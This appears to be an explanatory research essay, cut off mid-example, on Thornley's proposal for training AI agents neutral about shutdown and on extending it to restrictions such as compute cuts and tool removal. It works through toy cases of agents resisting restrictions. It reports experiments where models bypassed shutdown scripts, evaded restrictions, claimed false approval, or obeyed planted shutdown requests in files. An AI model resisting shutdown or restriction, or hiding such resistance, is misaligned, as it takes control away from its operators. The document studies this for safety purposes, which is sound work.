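# Making AI agents neutral about how restricted they are: extending the same-length approach to shutdown

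## How can an agent be made neutral about when it is shut down?

The POST-Agents Proposal is the philosopher Elliott Thornley's plan for training artificial agents that do not resist shutdown. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) sorts an agent's possible futures by how long the agent runs before its operators shut it down. He proposes training the agent to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent does not prefer a longer run, so it will not give up anything to get one.

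Besides shutting an agent down, operators can reduce its computing power, take away a tool, close its access to a network, or withdraw its authority to make purchases. An agent might resist these restrictions for much the same reasons it might resist shutdown. One could try sorting the agent's possible futures by how restricted it is, as Thornley sorts them by length, and training it to be neutral about that too. No published proposal appears to develop this idea fully, and whether it would work depends on what exactly makes the original version work.

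### The shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, defines the problem as that of designing agents that meet three conditions:

1. They shut down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. They do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. Otherwise, they pursue goals competently.

Without the third condition, the problem would be trivial, because a program that does nothing satisfies the other two. But if researchers could offer only agents that shut down and do little else, some developer would build useful agents instead.

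Many AI systems cannot resist being shut down. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it, so its operators can stop it whatever its goals are. But an agent with web access, a text channel to humans or a robot body could copy itself to new servers, make threats, or block access to its power supply. It could also have a motive to do so, because most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. Thornley cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an agent that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

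Evidence from actual systems is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive experiment so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that no significant harm was at stake, and that researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Some of what looks like resistance may therefore be confusion about instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent runs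 and addresses a related ambiguity by giving the agent a way to verify that a request is genuine. Agents still sometimes fail to stop, and one reason they give is that the task comes first.

Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the shutdown problem in 2015, asked for more than Thornley's three conditions. They wanted agents that tolerate attempts to alter them as well as to turn them off, do not deceive their programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them as the system evolves. They called such agents corrigible. Thornley's conditions cover shutdown but not alteration, and cutting an agent's computing power is closer to altering it than to shutting it down.

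In an online post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley says that training an agent to leave the button alone is worth trying, but he doesn't trust this training by itself. Trainers may fail to notice some kinds of manipulation and so fail to penalise them. The agent may learn an aversion only to the tricks that came up in training, and not to those it discovers later. An agent that recognises it is being trained may also behave well only until training ends. The more ambitious goal of making an agent that always does what people want faces the same difficulties. Thornley therefore looks for preferences that give the agent no incentive to interfere with the button, so that a weak aversion to interfering, or a small loss from doing so, would be enough to keep it away.

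### Preference as reliable choice

Thornley's model divides time into steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. A *trajectory* is one possible complete sequence of states and actions, and its *length* is the number of timesteps before the agent receives the shutdown signal. For example, if an agent's only goal is to make paperclips, the trajectory ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ means that it makes five paperclips, then four, and shuts down at the third timestep. This trajectory has length 2 because the shutdown step does not count.

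An agent rarely knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so it chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates.

In this work, "preference" is deliberately defined only in terms of choices. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. The definition does not involve feelings, or what the system internally represents as better or more rewarding. This is convenient for engineering, because researchers can offer an agent the same choice many times and count how often it picks each option, and a training process can reward a pattern of choices directly.

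An agent can lack a preference in two ways. Suppose someone offers you one of two envelopes, each with three dollar bills. You have no preference between them, but if someone adds a dollar to either one, you will take that one. This is *indifference*, a lack of preference that ends with any improvement ("sweetening") or worsening ("souring") of either option.

Thornley illustrates the other way to lack a preference with ice cream. Suppose you prefer mint choc chip to mint, but have no preference between mint and pistachio. If you were indifferent between mint and pistachio, you would prefer mint choc chip to pistachio. But you may well have no preference between those two either. In that case, you have a *preferential gap* between mint and pistachio, which is a lack of preference that survives at least some sweetening (improving one option) or souring (making one worse). An agent with no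 preferential gaps has *complete* preferences, and an agent with at least one has *incomplete* preferences.

### Why exact indifference is fragile

Soares and colleagues proved theorems in 2015 that suggest it is hard to make an agent indifferent about shutdown. Roughly, agents that maximise expected utility often have incentives either to prevent or to cause the pressing of their shutdown button. Thornley proved three theorems that extend this result to a wider class of agents.

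In the setting of Thornley's First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. The agent expects the button to be pressed with probability *g* if it leaves the button alone, with a lower probability if it tries to prevent the pressing, and with a higher probability if it tries to cause it. Thornley proves that, given some conditions on how the agent compares options and plans ahead, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers the opposite outcome will try to cause it. Safety in this setting therefore requires an agent with no preference either way. The Second Theorem, however, suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other. According to the Third Theorem, a patient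 agent will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will make larger ones.

Thornley's online post gives a simpler proof. Suppose we want an agent to make money. Let *l*₁ be a long trajectory in which it makes $1, and *l*₂ an equally long one in which it makes $2. To be useful, the agent must prefer *l*₂ to *l*₁. Let *s* be a shorter trajectory, in which someone presses the button earlier. Assume the agent's preferences are complete, so that any lack of preference is indifference.

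- If the agent is indifferent between *s* and *l*₁, then it must prefer *l*₂ to *s*, because *l*₂ is a sweetening of *l*₁. It now has a reason to prevent an early shutdown.
- If the agent is indifferent between *s* and *l*₂, then it must prefer *s* to *l*₁, because *l*₁ is a souring of *l*₂. It now has a reason to bring an early shutdown about.

So the agent can be indifferent between *s* and at most one of the two. That remains true of the whole set of long trajectories if we add others worth $3, $4 and so on. An engineer might make an agent exactly indifferent about shutdown for one particular pair of futures, but making one of them worth a dollar more or less would again give the agent a preference about whether the button is pressed.

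The proof depends on completeness. Without it, an agent can have a preferential gap between *s* and every long trajectory while still preferring more money to less among the long ones. This led Thornley to incomplete preferences.

Thorstad leaves most of the First Theorem's formal assumptions unchallenged but disputes its relevance to an agent that someone has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat whatever it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent can also learn from a shutdown request that people expect something bad to happen if it carries on, and an agent that gives weight to human wishes might then change its plans. That seems right for such agents, but Thornley's proposal is a safeguard in case training fails to produce one. Thorstad grants that his argument doesn't cover agents largely unconcerned with human preferences. The two mostly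 disagree about how likely those agents are.

### POST and length-neutrality

The central condition of the proposal is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two clauses:

1. When two trajectories are equally long, the agent will in many cases prefer one to the other.
2. When two trajectories differ in length, it never prefers either.

The first clause allows an agent to have goals. For example, a money-making agent can prefer $2 to $1 whenever the two trajectories are equally long. Under the second clause, it will choose at random between a short trajectory and a long one, even if the payoff of the long one rises to a million dollars.

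Economists and philosophers have long suspected that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Someone with the ice-cream preferences above might swap mint choc chip for pistachio, then pistachio for mint, and end up with a flavour they like less than the one they started with. Thornley replies that agents with preferential gaps can choose in ways that avoid such losses. In this sequence, they could do so by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

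A more immediate worry is that random choice between lengths sounds like random resistance to shutdown. If resisting means a long trajectory and allowing means a short one, won't the agent in effect toss a coin? It would if each action settled the length for certain. Thornley's reply is that real actions never do. Resistance can fail, and operators who meet no resistance may still change their minds. A realistic choice looks more like this:

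- Resist: shutdown at timestep 1 with probability 0.01, at timestep 2 with probability 0.99.
- Allow: shutdown at timestep 1 with probability 0.99, at timestep 2 with probability 0.01.

Both lotteries give some probability to the same two lengths. Thornley calls lotteries with the same set of possible lengths *same-length lotteries*, even if the probabilities of those lengths differ. He argues that a competent agent will only face choices of this kind. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero, and updated its beliefs in the standard way, could never raise that probability, whatever it observed. It would also accept a bet against that length on any terms.

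POST does not require random choice between same-length lotteries, so something else has to determine what the agent does. That is the job of a condition Thornley calls Neutrality, or length-neutrality: the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between trajectory lengths. In its precise form, the agent reliably chooses lottery X over lottery Y whenever

- X and Y give positive probability to all the same lengths,
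- for at least one of those lengths, the agent prefers X to Y conditional on that length, and
- for every one of those lengths, the agent either prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them conditional on that length.

Thornley derives Neutrality from POST and other conditions he expects competent agents to meet. Intuitively, an agent with no preference between two lengths has no reason to give anything up to make one more likely.

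### The paperclip case

In Thornley's example, training has gone wrong and produced an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips, and the agent recognises that people want to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at the first timestep and will probably shut down at the second. If it resists, it makes none at the first timestep, because resisting uses up the resources, but it will probably keep running through the second and make two paperclips then. The table gives total paperclips for each length.

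| Option | Length 1 | Length 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting gives (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 2) = 1.8 and not resisting gives (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2. If the agent resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at each length, but the length at which it makes more becomes much more likely.

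A length-neutral agent compares the options one column at a time. Allow yields one paperclip to Resist's none if the trajectory has length 1, and three to Resist's two if it has length 2. Allow is better conditional on each length, so the agent reliably chooses Allow. This comparison doesn't depend on the probabilities or on how much resisting uses up. Even if resisting used up only a hundredth of a paperclip, Resist would still be worse in both columns. For the same reason, the agent won't give up paperclips to make shutdown happen *earlier*, which the second condition of the shutdown problem also rules out.

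Readers who know some decision theory may recognise this reasoning as a notorious mistake. Thornley discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thorstad makes a similar point against Thornley's agents by comparing them to a tax dodger who reasons that he would be better off with the money whether or not he is jailed.

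Thornley replies that the car owner goes wrong only because he prefers having paid and kept his windshield to having saved $10 and lost it. The agent has no such preference for ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ over ⟨1, shutdown⟩, because the two differ in length. This shows that the agent makes no mistake by the standard of its own preferences, but it does less to answer Thorstad's main complaint. The people the agent works for may want the longer run and whatever it would have produced, and a neutral agent will not give anything up to secure it for them.

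### When resisting costs the agent nothing

Neutrality is enough to stop an agent from resisting shutdown only when resisting is worse for the agent at some length of time before shutdown and better at none. Thornley thinks this is true in almost all situations, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. He describes two kinds of exception.

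In one case, the paperclip agent builds a factory in the most convenient spot, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. Neutrality does not forbid this plan, because the agent gives up no paperclips to block the button. Thornley regards this as accidental and easy to guard against by providing several ways to shut the agent down, since the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

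The other exception, which is more troubling, arises in a version of the paperclip case where an agent that resists and survives goes on to make ten paperclips at the second timestep instead of two, because its survival is evidence that it is powerful enough to do so. Resisting is now worse than not resisting at length 1 (none against one) and better at length 2 (ten against three), so Neutrality no longer decides between them. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice. Surviving *without* having resisted would be good news too, since it suggests that people are willing to let the agent carry on, and he expects agents to be less certain about people than about their own power. He adds that surviving after a feeble attempt would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. Neutrality then favours feeble attempts over determined ones, and in his example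 the feeble attempt raises the chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. The first point is a prediction about agents that nobody has built yet, and the second depends on the evidence being as he describes.

Operators can also narrow the exceptions by making resistance less attractive to the agent. They could pledge to stop trading with an agent that they catch resisting, or train the agent to have the aversion to button manipulation that Thornley thought inadequate by itself. Even a weak and patchy aversion makes resistance less attractive, and any disadvantage is enough to deter a neutral agent.

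Neutrality alone also leaves many ordinary choices open. Thornley considers an agent that can either add $1 to a user's bank account now or invest, which adds nothing now but adds $3 at the next timestep if the agent is still running. Investing is worse at the short length and better at the long one, so Neutrality does not settle the choice. He derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its utilities conditional on each length and ignores how likely each length is. If a dollar counts the same at every length, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

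In the troubling case above, the stronger condition, Neutrality+, leads the agent to resist shutdown, whereas Neutrality left the choice open. If a paperclip counts the same at every length, Thornley's numbers give 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown and 0 + 10 = 10 for resisting. Much then depends on Thornley's argument that the resistance would be feeble.

### From incomplete preferences to POST-agents

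Thornley developed the idea in an entry for the AI Alignment Awards contest and then in the online post quoted above. He called it the Incomplete Preferences Proposal and based it on a principle called Timestep Dominance, which is closely related to what is now Neutrality. A later edition of *The Shutdown Problem* renames it the "POST-Agents Proposal" and directs readers to a newer statement. The new name is more specific, since many agents could have incomplete preferences without the gaps that matter for shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes up the same three-part problem and also argues for incomplete preferences, but starts from a different model, in which an AI system assists a human.

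*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reported the first experiments on the proposal. It introduced DReST, a scheme that gives an agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses the same trajectory length, and used it to train simple agents that move around a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to language models.

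## What does a length-neutral agent do about a restriction that leaves it running?

An agent that gives up nothing to avoid shutdown might also be careless about damage. A robot that doesn't care how long it runs might not look before it crosses a road. Thornley addresses this worry by defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal telling the agent to shut down, so being hit by a car doesn't count. If a car wrecks a robot at the first timestep and the signal arrives at the fifth, the trajectory has length 4, just as it would if the robot had worked the whole time. All trajectories in which the signal never arrives also count as the same length.

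### Cross or Wait

In Thornley's example, a length-neutral robot that collects rubbish can cross a road while cars are passing or wait until the road is clear. It is certain that the shutdown signal will arrive at timestep 5 whatever it does. If it crosses now, there is a 50% chance that a car disables it and it gets no utility. Otherwise it gets a utility of 1 at each of the four timesteps before shutdown. If it waits, it gets nothing at the first timestep and 1 at each of the next three.

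- Cross: (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0) = 2
- Wait: 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

The robot waits. Both options lead to trajectories of length 4, and POST allows an agent to have preferences between trajectories of equal length. So a length-neutral agent can give something up to stay in working order, even though it won't do so to postpone the shutdown signal.

### A cut in computing power

A cut in computing power also leaves the agent running but less able to pursue its goal. Thornley does not work through such a case, but his definitions are enough to construct one.

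Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. It makes five per timestep at full computing power, and would make one per timestep after its operators cut that power. The cut is due after the first timestep, and the agent is certain that the shutdown signal will arrive at timestep 3. It can accept the cut or block it, and blocking it uses up resources that would have made one paperclip.

- Accept: ⟨5, 1, shutdown⟩, a total of 6
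- Resist: ⟨4, 5, shutdown⟩, a total of 9

Both trajectories have length 2, so the agent is free to prefer the one with more paperclips, and it resists. Neutrality requires it to resist, because Resist is better at the only length with any probability, and a length-neutral agent reliably chooses the better option in that situation.

In the earlier shutdown case, resisting left the agent with one fewer paperclip at every length, and the only benefit was a higher chance of a longer run, which the agent ignored. Here, resisting brings a benefit within a run of fixed length, and the agent's preferences give it no reason to ignore that benefit.

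The agent also considers how likely its resistance is to work. If blocking the cut succeeds only half the time, resisting yields an expected 4 + (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 1) = 7 paperclips, which is still more than 6. In this example, resisting is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above one in four.

One could object that a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down. So suppose the shutdown signal may arrive at timestep 2 or 3. The table gives total paperclips for each length.

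| Option | Length 1 | Length 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the cut | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Resist the cut | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Resist is now worse at one length and better at the other, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Under Neutrality+, which adds up the utilities across lengths, the agent prefers to resist if a paperclip counts the same at every length.

More possible lengths make the problem worse. Suppose resisting means making *c* fewer paperclips at the first timestep and *d* more at every later one, and the agent thinks its run could have any length from 1 to *L*. At length *l*, resisting gains (*l* − 1)*d* − *c*. Over all the lengths, these gains add up to *dL*(*L* − 1)/2 − *cL*, which is positive whenever *d* is greater than 2*c*/(*L* − 1). With 21 possible lengths, the agent would give up one paperclip now to prevent a restriction that reduced its output by slightly more than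 a tenth of a paperclip per timestep.

Trainers could change this by adjusting how much a paperclip counts at each length. Thornley shows that they can make an agent act as if any fixed set of probabilities over lengths were correct. An agent that acted as if early shutdown were very likely would give up less to protect its later capacity, but it would also be less willing to make ordinary investments. An agent has a reason to resist the cut because it is willing to give up something now to get more later. That same willingness makes it useful, as in the previous section, where the agent gave up a dollar now to make three later.

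### Why the usual deterrents are weaker

A slight aversion to resisting is enough to stop a length-neutral agent from resisting shutdown if resisting brings it no benefit at any length. For a partial restriction, the aversion must outweigh what the agent would gain by keeping its capacity. In the example with a known shutdown time, that gain is three paperclips. A weak aversion might stop the agent from resisting a small cut to its capacity, but not a large one.

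Threatening to shut the agent down would not help either. Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless, because they will pursue a gain at each run length even if this makes early shutdown very likely. If the operators say "accept the spending cap or we will shut you down", the agent will not give anything up to avoid the shutdown. A penalty that reduced what the agent achieved within a run of a given length could still deter it, if the penalty was large enough and the agent expected the operators to impose it.

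If the agent resists a restriction, the operators can still shut it down, change its permissions and start it again. Thornley similarly relies on shutting down reckless agents and retraining them. Restarting the agent with new permissions would often work, and it limits how much harm the gap can do. But the operators have to notice the resistance first, and an agent that has kept its old access has a reason to hide this if discovery would mean losing it. Stopping the agent also interrupts its other work, which the operators may have chosen a partial restriction to avoid.

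### Restrictions short of shutdown

Operators can restrict an agent in many ways without sending it a shutdown signal:

- They can give it less computing power, through fewer processors, a shorter running time or a smaller model.
- They can take away tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code.
- They can make its access read-only, so that it can look at files and records but not change them.
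- They can cap its spending.
- They can require a person to approve certain actions before the agent takes them.

Organisations probably have more occasions to restrict an agent than to shut it down, since many reasons for restricting it involve no misbehaviour. A department may have to save money, or a new privacy rule may limit who can see certain records. Even when an agent has made mistakes, they may involve only one of its abilities. If an agent that handles accounts has been emailing the wrong customers, its operators can stop it sending emails and let it carry on sorting invoices.

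Partial restrictions are also useful when operators are unsure whether anything is wrong. A temporary spending cap does little harm if their suspicion is mistaken, and they can lift it the next day. If the agent resisted such measures, operators would have to either tolerate a possible problem or stop work that people depend on.

Soares and colleagues' broader notion of corrigibility covers this kind of control, but Thornley deliberately addresses only shutdown and refers readers to a 2024 work by Hudson for the reasons. Resistance to a spending cap is therefore outside the problem he set out to solve, and leaving it unsolved is not a flaw in his argument.

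Any extension of the same-length approach to restrictions has to distinguish a restriction that operators have commanded from a change in what the agent can actually do. If every loss of capacity counted as a kind of shutdown, a robot trained to be neutral about such losses would have no reason to wait for cars to pass before crossing a road.

### What current models do

These arguments concern agents with stable preferences, which may or may not describe current language models well. But experiments on shutdown give some indication of what might lead a model to resist a restriction.

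Thorstad reports that in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with the maths problems, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 67% of runs when told to allow it even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that this instruction took priority over literally any other. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the command from the user's message to the system prompt, even though the system prompt contains standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over the user's.

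The follow-up at DeepMind suggests why the models resisted shutdown. Explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance, but so did telling the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. That would be odd if the models had been trying to survive, since being wiped and replaced is presumably worse for such a model than a pause. The result fits better with models that kept going because they had a task to finish and unclear instructions about stopping. If so, a restriction that interferes with a task could provoke similar behaviour, even though it doesn't threaten to end the run.

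*ShutdownMod* also suggests that unfinished work matters. It reports 63,000 tests on seven models, using software tasks and recorded conversations with developers. When models could verify that a request was genuine, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on tasks that involved typing commands into a computer. Of the responses that did not comply, 12% to 26% gave the task's priority as the reason. Another model labelled these stated reasons, which may not be what caused the behaviour.

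One of the six requests in *ShutdownMod* came close to a partial restriction. It was a notice that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process, and had to stop immediately. In runs with no means of verification, models failed to comply with this request in 20.6% of tests on one set of tasks and 31.1% on another, compared with 0.9% and 3.1% for an emergency halt requested by a human overseer. In one response, the model Kimi K3 planned to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out, apparently treating the order to stop as a limit to work within.

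Willingness to comply can also be a weakness. When the researchers planted false shutdown requests in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never stopped. An agent that accepted every restriction without checking its source would have a similar problem, since anyone who could add text to what it reads might be able to disable its tools.

Some experiments threaten agents with less than shutdown. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each of ten models 25 times in each of 35 simulated workplace scenarios. While doing routine work, the agent discovered a threat to itself or its goals and an opportunity to misbehave. Shutdown was only one of the five kinds of threat. In other scenarios, a company halved the agent's running time, replaced its model with a much smaller one, removed a drafting tool, or required human approval for access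 to records more than 90 days old.

Rates of misconduct across all the scenarios ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Threats of shutdown and threats to the agent's goals tended to produce the most misconduct, but partial restrictions also produced some. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 misbehaved in the scenario with the halved running time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so at a high rate when an office planned to downgrade its model permanently. In another scenario, a software company moved its agent to a slower project-management system, and Grok 4.20 kept using the old one for a batch of work, partly because it was more efficient. The agent also claimed that this was approved in the records, so it may have misunderstood the rule instead of knowingly breaking it.

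These rates do not measure resistance to restriction as such, because they also count misbehavior that would not lift the restriction. In one healthcare scenario, an agent loses access to most of the patient information it uses to choose a specialist. It misbehaves if it books a convenient but possibly unsuitable specialist to protect its performance score, which is a serious failure but does not restore its access. The scenarios also pair different threats with different opportunities, so a higher rate for shutdown threats could be due to the opportunities. For some models the threat may hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved in 14.3% of runs with both a threat and an opportunity, and in 18.1% when they removed the threat. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, removing the threat reduced the rate from 62.1% to 34.5%.

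*The Shadow Self* (2026), another set of agent tests, lists restricted permissions as a possible source of pressure, but groups resistance to shutdown and resistance to restrictions as a single motive. Length-neutrality gives a reason to test them separately. Researchers could give an agent the same task in two sets of runs, where it faces shutdown in one set and the loss of a tool in the other. In both sets, the agent could prevent this by giving up the same thing. If the analysis above is right, training the agent to be length-neutral should stop it from making that sacrifice to prevent shutdown, but it could still do so to keep the tool.

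## Does the argument still work when futures are sorted by restriction level?

A length-neutral agent may resist a cut in computing power because it can prefer the more productive of two equally long runs. Giving it preferential gaps between restriction levels as well as between lengths might fix this. Thornley says in a footnote that conditions like POST could be useful wherever we want an agent to have preferences within contexts but not between them. He credits this suggestion to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

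### Preferences within a context

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want general-purpose AI assistants to behave like tools. People use a tool for a particular task and don't expect it to affect the world beyond that task. Most existing programs meet this standard by default, because they stop after a limited amount of computation and don't represent their own existence. An assistant may not meet it if it keeps running from one task to the next and has a model of the world that includes itself and its users.

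A designer might try to keep such an assistant tool-like by making its reward depend on context, such as the instruction it is following. At each timestep *t*, the assistant receives a reward *R*(*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ) that depends on its state *s*ₜ and context *c*ₜ. Within any one context, it pursues that context's goal. But its utility for a whole run is the sum of these rewards, Σ*R*(*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ), which is larger when it spends more time in rewarding contexts. The assistant therefore has an incentive to enter those contexts and stay in them, perhaps by persuading its user to give it easier instructions.

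Restriction levels can create the same incentive, as they did for the paperclip agent that resisted a cut in its computing power.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a remedy that builds on Thornley's. A schedule of contexts lists the contexts in order and the time at which each takes effect. The agent can rank any two trajectories that follow the same schedule, but has a preferential gap between any two that follow different schedules. Shutdown is a special case in which the agent moves to a context that never yields reward.

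They expect such an agent to have no reliable tendency to seek out some contexts or manipulate the schedule. They do not prove this, and it does not follow from the gaps in the agent's preferences alone, because an agent unsure which schedule will result has to choose between lotteries. They also warn that DReST, the training scheme for length-neutrality, may not apply to switches of context, and that it is unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale. Thornley's proofs cover lotteries, but he states them only for lengths.

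### From trajectories to lotteries

To generalise the proofs, we need to sort trajectories into cells so that each trajectory falls in exactly one. Sorting by length does this automatically, because the shutdown signal arrives at a single timestep or never. Sorting by restriction level may not, because an agent can pass through several levels in one run. Using whole schedules, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, solves this problem. The examples here instead assume that the level changes at most once, at a known time, so that each run counts as either "restricted" or "full".

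The cells should also take account of length. An agent with gaps only between levels could prefer a long run at full power to a short one, and would again have a reason to resist shutdown. A cell should therefore be something like "length 5, restricted", and the agent should have preferences only between trajectories in the same cell. I will hold length fixed in the examples so that only the level varies.

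Thornley first extends the lack of preference from trajectories to lotteries. He shows that a POST-agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries, given some further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet. He proves this separately for lotteries that share no possible lengths and for those that share only some.

Where there is no overlap, he uses Negative Dominance, which says that an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y must prefer at least one possible trajectory of X to at least one possible trajectory of Y. Suppose X can lead only to restricted trajectories and Y only to full ones. The agent has no preference between any trajectory of X and any trajectory of Y, so it has no preference between the lotteries.

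The argument is harder to make when two options share only some of their possible restriction levels. Suppose one option gives $3 at the restricted level for certain, while another gives $2 at the restricted level with probability 2/3 and $5 at the full level with probability 1/3. The first option looks better, because it probably leads to a trajectory the agent prefers and never leads to one it likes less. Under a condition called Non-Arbitrariness, an agent with any preferences between such partly overlapping lotteries must have them in sufficiently clear cases of this kind. But those preferences can form a cycle. The table shows this by adapting Thornley's example to restriction levels, with three equally likely states of the world.

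| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3, restricted | $3, restricted | $3, restricted |
| 2 | $2, restricted | $2, restricted | $5, full |
| 3 | $1, restricted | $4, full | $4, full |
| 4 | $3, full | $3, full | $3, full |
| 5 | $5, restricted | $2, full | $2, full |
| 6 | $4, restricted | $4, restricted | $1, full |

Each option beats the next in two of the three states, and option 6 beats option 1 in the same way. In the remaining state the restriction levels differ, so the agent prefers neither trajectory. If winning in two of three states counts as a clear case, the agent prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on up to 6, and also prefers 6 to 1. This violates Acyclicity, the condition that preferences never form a circle, so the agent can't have preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. A stricter standard for clear cases requires a longer circle, with more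 states and more payoffs.

This reasoning does not depend on length. It does require at least two levels with a good range of payoffs, and a level so restrictive that the agent can achieve nothing would not count. But Non-Arbitrariness applies to all the agent's choices at once, so two ordinary levels are enough to rule out preferences between partly overlapping lotteries everywhere.

### The ice-cream wheel

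Thornley's next condition, If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, says that an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make some of them more likely. He illustrates it with an ice-cream shop that gives you a free ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. You have no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel, and the server offers to make one more likely for a dollar. You should refuse, even if you would pay the dollar only when a particular flavour came up, or if the server would instead make one flavour blander.

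Thornley gives two further reasons to expect this of competent agents. The first involves an extra day on which customers may either choose a flavour or spin the wheel. It would be very strange for someone to be happy to spin the wheel on that day but pay a bribe when spinning is compulsory. The second is that training would discourage such bribes. If an agent that fetches coffee and chooses at random between two identical cups bribed the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely, it would be wasting its user's money.

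The first reason applies equally to restriction levels, but the second is weaker. Users don't care which of two identical cups they get, but they often care whether an agent has full computing power. If the agent spends $1 on extra processors and earns its user $7 more as a result, ordinary training would encourage the purchase. Thornley assumes that when a trained agent chooses at random between two options, its user probably has no preference between them either. This assumption is poor if trainers deliberately make the agent choose at random between levels that users do care about. Trainers might then have to train the agent not to pay for shifts, instead of expecting this to come with competence.

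Given the condition, Neutrality follows quickly. Write lottery X as *p*₁X₁ + … + *p*ₙXₙ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of cell *i* and Xᵢ is what X gives conditional on that cell. Similarly, write Y as *q*₁Y₁ + … + *q*ₙYₙ. Suppose every cell has positive probability under both lotteries, and the agent weakly prefers Xᵢ to Yᵢ in every cell and strictly in at least one. The agent lacks a preference between any two of the Xᵢ, because they belong to different cells. Choosing Y would therefore mean accepting a less preferred result in at least one cell to shift probability between outcomes among which the agent has no preference, so it reliably chooses X. If the cells are restriction levels, this is level-neutrality, which means that the agent never accepts a less preferred result within a level to shift probability between levels.

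Thornley numbers the cells from the shortest length to the longest, but the proof doesn't use their order. Operators therefore don't need to decide whether an agent without email is more restricted than one without a web browser. The proof uses only the lack of preference between lotteries with no cells in common, which follows from POST and Negative Dominance, so someone who doubts Non-Arbitrariness can still accept Neutrality.

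Thornley also reports another derivation, from unpublished work by Sami Petersen. A trajectory's *comparability class* contains every trajectory the agent can compare with it, meaning that the agent either prefers one of the two or is indifferent between them. Petersen's condition, Comparability Class Dominance, is roughly that an agent prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X conditional on every class and strictly prefers X conditional on at least one. This condition doesn't mention length. If an agent can compare any two trajectories at the same level and none at different levels, its comparability classes are the levels, and level-neutrality follows immediately. This derivation is shorter, but its main assumption is so close to its conclusion that it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts level-neutrality.

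### Accepting a restriction

Suppose an agent processes invoices, and its operators plan to cut its computing power for the coming month. The agent can accept the cut or try to block it, but trying takes time in which it could process a thousand invoices. There is a small chance that the operators will change their minds even if the agent accepts, and an attempt to block the cut may fail. The table gives the number of invoices the agent would process in each case, in thousands.

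| Option | Restricted | Full | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 3 (probability 0.9) | 10 (probability 0.1) | 3.7 |
| Resist | 2 (probability 0.1) | 9 (probability 0.9) | 8.3 |

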